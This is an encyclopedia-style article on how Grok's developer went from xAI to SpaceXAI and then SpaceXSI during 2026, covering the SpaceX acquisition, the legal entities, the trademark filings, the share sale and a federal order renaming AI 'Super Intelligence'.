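# The names of Grok's developer in 2026: xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI

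## xAI before 2026 and the different kinds of company name

SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, is an American artificial intelligence company. It makes Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. Elon Musk founded the company as xAI in 2023, and SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, has owned it since February 2026. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceXSI in October.

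| Date | Event | Brand name in use |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Musk registers X.AI Corp. in Nevada | none yet |
| 12 July 2023 | Musk announces the company | xAI |
| 28 March 2025 | xAI takes over X Corp., owner of the social network X | xAI |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | xAI |
| May 2026 | Musk announces the name SpaceXAI | xAI |
| 6 July 2026 | The company adopts the new name | SpaceXAI |
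| 4 October 2026 | Musk says he will change SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI | SpaceXAI |
| 10 October 2026 | The company's X account becomes SpaceX Super Intelligence, @SpaceXSI | SpaceXSI |

Musk announced both new names before the company used them. The company began using SpaceXAI about two months after he announced it. He announced SpaceXSI in a post on 4 October, the day Reuters published *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), and the company's X account had the new name six days later.

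### The founding and the 2025 deal with X Corp.

Musk registered two companies, X.AI Corp. and X Corp., in Nevada on 9 March 2023. He merged Twitter, Inc., the owner of the social network he had bought the previous October, into X Corp. His preference for the letter X goes back to X.com, an online bank he co-founded in 1999. He started xAI with 11 researchers and announced it on 12 July 2023. The company unveiled Grok on 4 November. Grok worked inside the social network from the beginning, so the two businesses were already close in practice, but they were legally separate companies that Musk controlled.

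That changed on 28 March 2025, when Musk wrote on X that "@xAI has acquired @X in an all-stock transaction", meaning that xAI paid in shares, not cash. Saudi Gazette's *Elon Musk’s xAI acquires X in all-stock deal* (2025) reproduced the post. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025) put X's value at $45 billion before subtracting its $12 billion of debt, and the combined value of the two companies at $113 billion after subtracting it.

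These were Musk's own figures, and he controlled both the buyer and the seller. Neither company was publicly traded, so neither had to disclose its finances (Ortutay, 2025). The valuations therefore show how Musk divided the combined business among its shareholders, but they are weaker evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid.

The legal buyer of X was X.AI Holdings Corp., although headlines named xAI. X.AI Holdings Corp. was a new holding company, a company whose purpose is to own other companies, and it was placed above both businesses. Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the banks on a loan to xAI, describes the purchase this way in *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*. So does SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus that SpaceX filed before it sold shares to the public. It states that X.AI Holdings Corp. bought X Holdings Corp.,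 the parent of X Corp.

The chatbot was still called Grok, the social network was still X, and the AI company was still xAI. The only new name was the holding company's, which ordinary users had no reason to come across.

### What a renaming can touch

At the end of 2025, xAI had several names. It could change some of them in an afternoon, but others depended on a state registry or a trademark office. A statement such as "xAI is now SpaceXAI" can therefore be true of one name and false of another on the same day.

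A company uses its brand name with the public and its legal name to register and sign contracts. SpaceX's legal name, which few people use, is Space Exploration Technologies Corp., as given on the cover of the prospectus. xAI's legal name, X.AI Corp., was closer to its brand name.

However, Grok's users had a contract with X.AI LLC, which X.AI Corp. wholly owned, according to Davis Polk. (An LLC, or limited liability company, is a legal form with simpler rules than a corporation.) Users made their agreement with "xAI, L.L.C." under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) of 2 January 2025, but with X.AI LLC under its *Terms of Service* (2025) of 14 February. The two sets of terms don't show whether the company had changed its legal name or xAI had moved the contract to another company with a nearly identical one. Both versions open by welcoming the user to xAI, so the brand name had not changed.

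Conversely, a large change of ownership can leave the contracting name unchanged. X.AI LLC was still the other party in xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) of 9 June, more than two months after the deal with X Corp. It was the licensor in November, when xAI (2025) updated the licence under which outsiders may use some of its models and other material. It was still the other party in xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) of 10 April, when SpaceX had owned the business for two months.

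Most people can ignore legal names, but someone who wants to sue needs them. Ex Populus' *Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in California, lists two defendants from the xAI group, X.AI Corp. (a Nevada corporation) and X.AI LLC (a Nevada limited liability company). The name "xAI" alone would not have identified either. A company may also register an additional name for use in a particular state. On 1 January 2025, X Corp. registered in Texas to do business as "X Internet Corp."

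A handle is the @name that identifies an account on X. The company's was @xai. A handle has little or no legal weight, but it is often the first thing to change, because the account holder needs only an unused handle and no permission from a registry. X had also been part of the same group as xAI since March 2025, which presumably made changing the handle even easier.

xAI's web address was x.ai. It was harder to give up than a handle because the company's support and legal departments had their e-mail there, and other people's pages and documents linked to it. This may be why the address outlived the brand. In SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which the company updated on 27 October 2026, the brand is SpaceXSI and the legal name is SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, but users still go to x.ai for more information and write to an x.ai address to appeal against a suspension. The terms also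 refer to a "SpaceXSI Community License Agreement", and the link leads to an account named "xai-org" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Trademarks have their own timetable. A trademark is a sign, usually a word or a picture, that one owner may reserve for particular goods and services. The owner applies for each sign separately, and again in other countries, so a logo has its own application. One of xAI's applications, for a picture without any words, dates from 10 April 2025, according to *Serial Number 99130028*, trademarkregistration.app's copy of the US data. The trademark office suspended its examination three months later. A company can therefore change its logo without changing its name, or the reverse, and the paperwork for one does not cover the other.

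The owner of a trademark can change while the mark stays the same, as happened with the word mark XAI GROK. X.AI Corp. applied for it in the United States on 23 December 2023, and the application was still pending in August 2025. The entry *XAI GROK* on trademarkregistration.app lists two later owners, "X.AI, LLC" and "X.AI LLC", which differ by a comma. In Canada, CIPO's *XAI GROK* records an application by X.AI Corp. on 21 June 2024 and lists X.AI LLC as the present owner.

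A company can also apply for a trademark before it uses the name, because US law accepts applications for marks that the applicant only intends to use. SpaceX applied for SPACEXAI on this basis on 6 May 2026, two months before the AI company took that name. The US Patent and Trademark Office's record lists the applicant as the parent company, Space Exploration Technologies Corp., rather than X.AI LLC (USPTO, 2026). On 1 August the application was still waiting for an examiner, although SpaceXAI had been the brand for almost four weeks. A trademark filing is therefore decent evidence that a company plans to use a name, but poor evidence of when or whether it did.

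The last kind of name is the product name. At the end of 2025, xAI's main products were Grok and Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia it had launched in October. Neither name contains the company's name, so renaming the company does not affect them. But the glossary of SpaceX's prospectus lists "xAI Gov", a version of Grok for government customers, alongside Grok Business, Grok Enterprise and SuperGrok. A change of brand makes "xAI Gov" out of date, along with the trademark XAI GROK, which combines the company and product names.

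Musk's social media company had already gone through a similar change of names. On 4 April 2023 Twitter, Inc. told a court that it no longer existed and had become part of X Corp. The social network itself was still called Twitter for more than three months, until an X replaced the bird in its logo in July. X Corp. kept the Twitter trademarks, and in December 2025 it was suing another company for infringing them.

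### Subsidiary and division

A subsidiary is a separate legal company that another company owns. It needs a registered name to sign contracts, hold trademarks and appear as a defendant. A division is only a part of a company and has no legal name of its own, though it may have a well-known brand and thousands of employees. The company signs contracts for it. Management can rename a division by doing little more than deciding to, but changing a subsidiary's legal name requires a filing with the state, which is Nevada for X.AI LLC.

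At the end of 2025, X.AI Holdings Corp. was the parent company of the xAI group. Its subsidiaries were X Corp. and X.AI Corp., which had X.AI LLC as its own subsidiary. This structure meant that people used Grok under different terms in its own app and on X. In its terms of April 2026, xAI describes itself as "a separate company from X Corp." and says that those terms do not apply to Grok on the X platform, where X's own terms apply.

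The April statement is correct if "xAI" means X.AI LLC, as the terms define it. But SpaceX's prospectus defines "xAI" as X.AI Holdings and its subsidiaries, which makes X Corp. part of xAI. Both usages are valid, but a reader who applies one document's definition to the other will get the ownership wrong.

The prospectus has a third term, the "AI segment", which covers Grok, X and SpaceX's computing capacity for AI. A segment is an accounting category that companies with several lines of business use to show investors how each is doing. Like a division, it has no legal existence of its own, so SpaceX could describe much the same business as a segment on one page and as a group of companies on another.

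Journalists often avoid saying whether Grok's developer is a subsidiary or a division of SpaceX. In October 2026 Reuters called it SpaceX's "AI unit", which could mean either. Musk had been less careful in May, when he announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and that Grok and X would be the AI division of SpaceX. Taken literally, this would have left no separate legal name to change. But on 27 October Grok's users still had their contract with a Nevada company, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, according to SpaceXSI's terms. Since a division cannot be an LLC, Grok's developer was still a subsidiary, at least in the legal sense.

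## February 2026: SpaceX buys xAI and keeps its name

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. The purchase included the social network X, which already belonged to the xAI group. The terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). It was the largest merger or acquisition ever, according to LSEG data in Reuters' *Exclusive-The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). The companies had signed SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) on 31 January, two days before the deal closed.

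### The exchange ratio

SpaceX paid in its own shares and gave 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. The ratio follows from two prices in the merger agreement, $75.46 for an xAI share and $526.59 for a SpaceX share:

$75.46 ÷ $526.59 = 0.1433

Someone with 1,000 xAI shares therefore received 143.3 SpaceX shares, worth about $75,460. On the day of the deal, *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says* (Wang, 2026) reported the ratio and the price of $75.46 per xAI share. Both figures match the agreement, which SpaceX later made public with its prospectus. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) gave $526.59 as the price of an xAI share, but that was the price of a SpaceX share. The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO* matches each price to the right company.

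Later documents use different figures because SpaceX split each of its shares into five on 4 May. Adjusted for the split, the ratio is 0.7165 and the price is about $105.32.

xAI's shareholders received SpaceX shares, but people who worked for xAI could choose to take $75.46 in cash for each unrestricted share instead. Reuters called the deal "all-stock", which is nearly right. Investors who had agreed in December 2025 to buy new xAI shares but had not yet completed the purchase received the right to buy SpaceX shares instead.

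Since SpaceX paid in shares, the ratio of the two companies' valuations mattered more to investors than the valuations themselves. If both companies had been valued at half as much, xAI's shareholders would still have ended up with about a fifth of the combined company. The question for SpaceX's other shareholders was whether xAI was worth a quarter as much as SpaceX.

There was little outside evidence that the price was fair. According to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026), the companies had no fairness opinion, an investment bank's written view on whether a price is fair. Musk controlled both sides, as he had in the deal with X Corp., and xAI's board had only one director. By Musk's figures, xAI and X together had been worth $113 billion ten months earlier. xAI had since raised $20 billion in a funding round, but that explains only a small part of the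 increase in value.

### Data centres in orbit

Musk explained the deal in a memo on SpaceX's website. AI data centres need a great deal of electricity and cooling, and he argued that supplying enough power on Earth would impose hardship on nearby communities and the environment. Satellites would have sunlight almost all the time and cost little to run. He wrote that space was "obviously the only way to scale" AI in the long term, and estimated that it would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*). Under this plan, SpaceX would launch the computing power that xAI needed.

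On 30 January, the day before SpaceX and xAI signed their merger agreement, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites' radio frequencies, for permission to launch up to one million data-centre satellites. They would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km and connect by optical links to each other and to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. SpaceX also asked for an exemption from the usual launch deadlines, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

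The FCC approved the satellites on 25 November 2026. SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033 and half of them by November 2038, according to Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The American Astronomical Society objected that the satellites would harm astronomy, but the FCC considered that issue outside its jurisdiction.

The application is good evidence that SpaceX was serious about the idea, but it doesn't explain why SpaceX had to buy xAI. SpaceX could have launched the satellites and rented the computing power to xAI or anyone else.

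Musk's schedule also looks optimistic. In its prospectus, SpaceX expected to launch the first of these satellites "as early as 2028". His two to three years would end between February 2028 and February 2029, so orbit would have to become the cheapest option almost as soon as the first satellites were launched. The plan also depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, which Musk has claimed will one day launch every hour with up to 200 tons on board. Mogensen wrote in *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* that, as of February, Starship was behind schedule and had done little to show that it could put satellites into orbit.

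Other technology companies disagreed about putting data centres in orbit. Google was working on solar-powered satellites with AI chips and hoped to launch a prototype as soon as 2027. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Associated Press in January that he would be surprised if data centres moved from land to orbit.

### xAI's need for money

Reporters also pointed to xAI's finances as a more immediate reason for the deal. The Decoder reported that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month more than it earned and had almost no direct revenue, and considered this a major factor. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) added that much of xAI's revenue came from Musk's other businesses. The group had taken on $12 billion of debt with X in 2025 and had borrowed at least $5 billion since.

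SpaceX was in a much better position to raise money. It was preparing to sell shares to the public later in the year, and some banks estimated that it could raise more than $50 billion.

The price of xAI's bonds supports this explanation. xAI had borrowed $3 billion the previous summer at 12.5% interest, a risky borrower's rate. Investors paid 107 cents per dollar of this debt before the news of the deal, 111 cents after Reuters first reported the talks, and 113.5 cents two days after the merger. They evidently thought xAI was more likely to repay them with SpaceX as its owner.

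Musk's stated reason may still have been sincere. Data centres in orbit would be very expensive, and he wanted the sale of SpaceX shares to help pay for them. But xAI needed the money whether or not the orbital data centres ever worked.

### Why xAI stayed a separate company

SpaceX could have absorbed xAI completely. It chose a triangular merger, which takes its name from the third company that the buyer sets up for the purpose. SpaceX set up two of them in Nevada, K2 Merger Sub Inc. and K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC, and the merger had two steps:

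1. K2 Merger Sub Inc. merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., the parent company of the xAI group. X.AI Holdings Corp. survived, with SpaceX as its only owner.
2. Immediately afterwards, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC and ceased to exist. The surviving company took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

Reuters learned the reasons for this structure from unnamed people who knew about the deal, and asked lawyers and analysts to comment. The strongest reason for keeping a separate company was to limit legal liability. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer at Hughes Hubbard & Reed, explained that an acquired company that becomes a subsidiary does not necessarily pass its existing liabilities to the parent. This mattered because European authorities were investigating X over sexualised fake images that Grok had allegedly made of real women and children. Reuters went further and wrote that the structure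 protects SpaceX from "any legal liability" from xAI. That is probably too strong, and even if SpaceX is protected, a large fine would reduce the value of a company it had just bought for $250 billion.

Debt was another reason for the two-step merger. Lenders can often demand repayment when a borrower changes hands. The two-step structure avoided this, so xAI could keep its existing loans while interest rates were high. It might have kept them anyway, because the debt contracts made an exception for buyers affiliated with Musk. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, thought SpaceX would presumably count as one, but the structure meant xAI did not have to rely on that exception.

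The tax advantage went to xAI's shareholders, who could put off paying tax on their new SpaceX shares until they sold them. The merger agreement treats the two steps as a single reorganisation for tax purposes. This is a weaker reason for keeping xAI separate, since US law can give the same treatment to a direct merger in which the buyer pays in shares.

Securities lawyers said another possible benefit was that SpaceX might not have to include xAI's accounts when it applied to sell shares to the public, if xAI was small enough compared with SpaceX (under 20% on measures such as assets or income). But SpaceX included the past results of both xAI and X in its prospectus, because the companies had been under common control before the mergers.

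### The name after the merger

SpaceX kept xAI's name for its new subsidiary, though it could have introduced a new one on 2 February. Under the merger agreement, K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC became X.AI Holdings LLC, so the legal name of xAI's parent company changed only from "Corp." to "LLC".

Musk also kept using the xAI brand. On 11 February, he told the staff that xAI would have four areas: Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, the video product Imagine, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) covered the meeting. On 12 February, he published a recruiting message inviting people to "Join xAI" if they liked the idea of mass drivers (electromagnetic launchers) on the Moon sending satellites into space. SatNews (2026) quoted the message and gave his title as CEO of SpaceX and xAI.

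The company kept its X handle, @xai, until 6 July, when the account posted "We are now @SpaceXAI" (Pulse 2.0, 2026). Its web address, x.ai, also stayed the same. The merger changed xAI's owner, but the public knew the company by the same name for the next five months.

### New managers from SpaceX

xAI's leadership changed much more than its name. Half of the founding team had left by 11 February, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The merger can't explain all of the turnover, because xAI had also lost its general counsel, its chief financial officer and its head of product engineering over the previous year.

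The departures continued in March. On 12 March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Guodong Zhang, the co-founder in charge of image generation, announced the same day that he had left, as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported. Only two of Musk's 11 co-founders remained, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen. Kroiss led pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of data. Nordeen was one of Musk's closest aides. Kroiss told people in March that he was leaving, and Nordeen left on 27 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

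In April, Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX senior vice president in charge of Starlink, also became president of xAI. He told staff in a memo that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors and announced another reorganisation of the engineering team, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. xAI's chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong, left the same month (Wayt, *SpaceX and xAI*, 2026).

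In June, Jack Garabedian, who like Nicolls came from Starlink, took over the team of several hundred experts who train Grok in subjects such as finance and science. He was a Starlink engineer and had been at SpaceX since 2021. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported his appointment four months after the merger and still called the company xAI.

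## May to July 2026: xAI becomes SpaceXAI

On 6 May 2026, Musk wrote on X that "xAI will be dissolved as a separate company" and would just be SpaceXAI, "the AI products from SpaceX". techyes' *xAI is becoming SpaceXAI* (2026) quoted the post and noted that the company also called itself SpaceXAI that day, when it announced a deal with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company put the new name on its X account two months later.

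Under the deal, Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of computing power, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Files 'SpaceXAI' Trademark for Orbital Computing* (2026), an article on a Tesla accessories shop's blog. Anthropic expected to be using the whole data centre before the end of May, mainly for paying Claude users.

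Claude competes with Grok, so Musk explained why he had agreed. He said he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic the week before, and "no one set off my evil detector". He also said he no longer needed Colossus 1 for Grok, "as SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2". Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026) reproduced both remarks. In the second, Musk used the new name for work the company had done as xAI.

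Musk didn't say the Anthropic deal was the reason for the new name, and the two announcements may have been made on the same day only because both were ready. The deal did suit a name with SpaceX in it, though. Anthropic was buying computing power rather than Grok, and it was also interested in working with the company on several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit, which would need rockets.

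### What "dissolved" meant

When a company legally dissolves, it pays its debts, distributes what is left to its owners and ceases to exist. A company can also cease to exist by merging into another, as X.AI Holdings Corp., the old parent of the xAI group, did in the February purchase. When Musk posted in May, it was unclear whether the group's remaining companies would also cease to exist.

Six days later, on 12 May, xAI updated its terms for business customers, which cover Grok Business and the API (the interface through which developers use Grok in their own software). The customer's contract was still with X.AI LLC, the company that supplies Grok, and the terms still used "xAI" as its short name. The company could have put the new name in this update if it had been ready to use it, but its legal department had had little time, so the terms show only that the change had not happened yet.

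SpaceX's prospectus is better evidence because investors can sue over false statements in it, which gave SpaceX good reason to describe its subsidiaries accurately. SpaceX released the first public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 20 May and amended it on 1 June. In the June version's glossary, SpaceX still defined "xAI" as X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries, so the group still existed almost four weeks after Musk's post. The glossary has no entry for "SpaceXAI".

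SpaceX called the business itself its AI segment and defined it as "our AI business". The other segments were Space (rockets and spacecraft) and Connectivity (Starlink). SpaceX also called Grok "our family of frontier models" and used "our" for X and the Falcon 9 rocket. This sounds like Musk's "AI products from SpaceX", but SpaceX defined "our" to include its subsidiaries, so readers cannot tell from the word which company owns Grok.

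Musk may have meant only that xAI would stop running as a separate business with its own brand and managers. That was already happening, as Michael Nicolls of Starlink had been its president since April. If so, the post was a fair description of SpaceX's plans. Some coverage went further. Basenor, for example, wrote that SpaceX would fully absorb xAI, and a reader could easily have concluded that no subsidiary would remain.

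SpaceX also had a reason to keep X.AI LLC separate, because absorbing it would have undone much of the protection from xAI's liabilities that the structure of the February merger gave SpaceX.

Musk wrote that xAI "will be" dissolved, so documents from May and June can't prove him wrong. xAI, by then called SpaceXSI, updated its consumer terms on 27 October. Those terms are harder to reconcile with a literal dissolution, because consumers were still contracting with a Nevada LLC.

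### The trademark applications

SpaceX applied for the trademark SPACEXAI on the day of Musk's post. The application is for the word in plain characters, so it covers the name in any typeface but not a logo. It lists goods and services in eight of the classes that trademark offices use to sort them. The USPTO record includes the following:

| Class | Examples from the application |
|---|---|
| 9 (software and equipment) | Satellite receivers, chatbots, software for making video games with AI |
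| 35 (business services) | Advertising, market research, business data analysis |
| 36 (finance) | Secure commercial transactions |
| 38 (telecommunications) | Satellite internet, mobile phone service, text messaging, online forums |
| 39 (transport) | Launching other organisations' payloads into space |
| 41 (education and publishing) | Seminars, blogs, online journals |
| 42 (computing and science) | Cloud storage, online AI software, scientific research |
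| 45 (social services) | Online communities for social networking |

The list covers most of what SpaceX, Starlink, X and xAI did. It is broad enough to include rocket launches and phone contracts, though SpaceX probably did not plan to sell either under the name SpaceXAI. Companies often apply for more than they need because US rules do not let them add goods to an application later. Before the office registered the name, SpaceX would have to show that it was using it for the listed goods and services, and remove any for which it could not.

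The applicant's identity is more informative. SpaceX applied for SPACEXAI itself, whereas xAI had been applying for trademarks through its own company. For example, GleanMark, a trademark database, lists a November 2025 application for GALAXY MIND, a name for cloud computing and server hosting. SpaceX's application makes sense because a subsidiary that owned the name would control a trademark containing its parent's brand. It also fits Musk's description of SpaceXAI as a label for SpaceX's products. But a parent company can own a brand and license it to a subsidiary, so the application is not evidence that SpaceX was about to dissolve X.AI LLC.

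There may have been a second application. Basenor reported two, one of which (covering satellite positioning, internet service, cloud storage and social networking) matches the USPTO record. The other reportedly covered "satellite-based data center services and orbital computing infrastructure", along with cloud software that uses AI to process data. A second application is plausible because the one in the USPTO record covers almost everything except data centres in orbit, the main reason Musk had given for buying xAI. Basenor dated both applications to 7 May, but the USPTO's date of 6 May is preferable for the one that matches.

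### The June share sale

SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. It had set out these terms on 3 June in its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), and trading began on 12 June. The banks that managed the sale also exercised their option to buy 83,333,333 more shares, which brought the total to about $85.7 billion, according to *Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (SpaceX, 2026).

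The preparations for the sale overlapped with the change of name:

| Date in 2026 | Share sale | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | SpaceX files its plans confidentially | xAI |
| 6 May | | Musk announces SpaceXAI, and SpaceX applies for the trademark |
| 7 May | SpaceX submits a second confidential draft | |
| 20 May | SpaceX files the prospectus publicly | |
| 1 June | SpaceX amends the prospectus | The glossary still has "xAI" |
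| 12 June | Trading begins | |
| 6 July | | The company adopts SpaceXAI |

SpaceX was already preparing the sale five weeks before Musk announced the name, based on the date of the first filing given in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The second draft, SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 2 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came one day after his post.

SpaceX had an interest in presenting itself as an AI company. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reported that SpaceX told investors its businesses could compete for a total market of $28.5 trillion a year, of which AI made up $26.5 trillion, or 93%. Rockets, Starlink and mobile service together accounted for about $2 trillion. On the cover of its prospectus, SpaceX gave its main industry code as 7370, for computer programming and data processing, although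 there is a separate code for makers of missiles and space vehicles.

The AI business was also expensive. With xAI and X included, SpaceX had a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Axios, and lost another $4.27 billion in the first three months of 2026. Investors had to believe in the future of AI at SpaceX to accept such large losses. Teslarati, a news site that covers Musk's companies, argued that SpaceX needed a story about AI to justify the valuation it wanted. A name that combined SpaceX and AI would have helped to tell that story.

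This explains the announcement in May better than the change in July. If SpaceX had wanted the new name mainly to sell shares, it would presumably have put the name in the prospectus glossary and on the X account before 12 June. Instead, the company adopted the name more than three weeks after trading began.

The sale may have caused the delay. For 25 days after the date of a final prospectus, dealers may have to give buyers a copy, and companies are usually careful about publicity during that period. If SpaceX dated its final prospectus 11 June, the day before trading began, the 25th day was 6 July, the day xAI became SpaceXAI. The timing could be a coincidence, since Musk had not been especially careful in May, when he announced the name two weeks before the prospectus became public.

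### The change on 6 July

On 6 July, the @xai account became @SpaceXAI and posted "We are now @SpaceXAI" with a video and a new logo modelled on SpaceX's. In May, no official logo had been available, so Tesla North illustrated its article with a "concept".

Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that SpaceX kept its own X account for its rockets and launches. Only the AI business had a new name. The parent company was still SpaceX, and its shares still traded under the symbol SPCX, so Engadget was misleading when it called SpaceXAI the name of the "combined company".

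Some outlets date the change to 7 July, most likely because of time zones. X shows post times in the reader's local time, so a post made in Texas on 6 July is dated 7 July in Berlin if it went up after 5 p.m. Texas time, and in Tokyo if it went up after 10 a.m. Engadget's copy of the post is dated 6 July.

When Engadget published its article, the company's website already showed the new name and logo, but its address was still x.ai. Grok 4.5, the first model the company released as SpaceXAI, came out on 8 July, two days after the change. Its name followed the same pattern as those of earlier models.

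### The legal name SpaceXAI LLC

The company also took the legal name SpaceXAI LLC, but the available records do not give the exact date. The change came after 12 May, when X.AI LLC was still the contracting company in the business terms, and no later than 4 October, when a company named SpaceXAI LLC applied for a trademark. By 27 October the contracting company was SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Grok's developer therefore had the legal name SpaceXAI LLC for less than six months, and possibly much less.

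Engadget's article suggests that the change came after 6 July. Citing Stocktwits, a social network for investors, it reported that the new brand had not yet reached official filings. This is weak evidence, since "official filings" could mean SpaceX's reports to investors rather than the company's registration in Nevada. The date on the Nevada filing that changed the name would settle the question.

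SpaceXAI LLC was probably X.AI LLC under a new name, since the company that supplied Grok was a Nevada LLC before and after the change. If so, customers did not need new contracts, because a company that changes its legal name keeps the same debts, lawsuits and agreements. If SpaceX had dissolved X.AI LLC instead, it would first have had to transfer those agreements to another company or end them.

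## September 2026: the federal order to say "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, twelve weeks after SpaceXAI began using its new name, President Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order required nothing of SpaceXAI, but five days later Musk said he would rename the company SpaceXSI.

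### How Trump settled on the term

Trump had objected to the word "artificial" for more than a year. In July 2025, when he launched his AI Action Plan, he said that he couldn't stand the name and that the technology was "pure genius". In December he suggested "supreme intelligence" while signing an order against state AI laws. Both remarks appear in a history of the idea by Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

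Trump announced his final choice, "super", in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said all US documents would use the word from then on, and he hoped the rest of the world's would too. A State Department official then told American diplomats to replace "Artificial Intelligence" in their documents, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, used the new term at the UN the next day. Parts of the government were already changing their terminology a week before the order.

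Trump also polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, but accounts of the vote differ. Hendrix dates a poll to 19 September, before the speech, with Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence among the options. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, describes a vote after the speech, in which "super" beat "superior" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. There may have been two polls. If Stanciuc has the order of events right, the second came after Trump had already announced his choice to the UN.

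### What the order requires

The order applies to executive departments and agencies, such as the State Department and the Department of Energy. It does not apply to Congress, the courts or the states. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) goes through the documents that agencies must change and those they may leave alone:

| Document | Term |
|---|---|
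| Official correspondence and public communications | Super Intelligence |
| Agency websites, reports and policy documents | Super Intelligence |
| Other new documents that are not laws | Super Intelligence |
| Existing statutes | Artificial Intelligence, unless Congress amends them |
| Existing regulations, contracts and grants | Artificial Intelligence, unless someone changes them later |
| Earlier presidential orders and technical documents | Artificial Intelligence, unless someone changes them later |

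Agencies must make the change "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Many of the laws they carry out refer to artificial intelligence, and an agency can presumably still use that term when it needs a statute's exact wording.

Under another clause, which is harder to interpret, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, takes this to cover press releases, websites, new policy documents and official correspondence, which would add little to the main instruction. That reading is more plausible than the literal one, which might require an agency to ignore a letter about AI. Agencies can hardly refuse to acknowledge a term that appears in the laws they enforce.

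The order gives Super Intelligence the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the section, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition is so broad that it would seem to include a spam filter, which predicts which messages are unwanted, and the software a streaming service uses to recommend films.

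Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to put into law. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, Kratsios also had to consider changes to the existing references to AI in federal statutes and suggest any further action the president might take. One question was whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the old one. Replacing it could change which systems the laws cover, since a narrower definition might exclude some and a wider one might add others.

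The 60 days ended on 28 November. On 6 December, Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the meaning of the term. It would remain the meaning whether or not Kratsios had made a proposal, because only Congress can change the statute. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed on 1 December that from the next year Congress would not call AI "SI", except for a frontier language model that was close to superintelligence or had reached it.

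### What it means for private companies

Trump's order instructs agencies and does not require any private company to change its name, its products' names or the words it uses. Because existing contracts are exempt, the order did not change the agreements of companies already working for the government.

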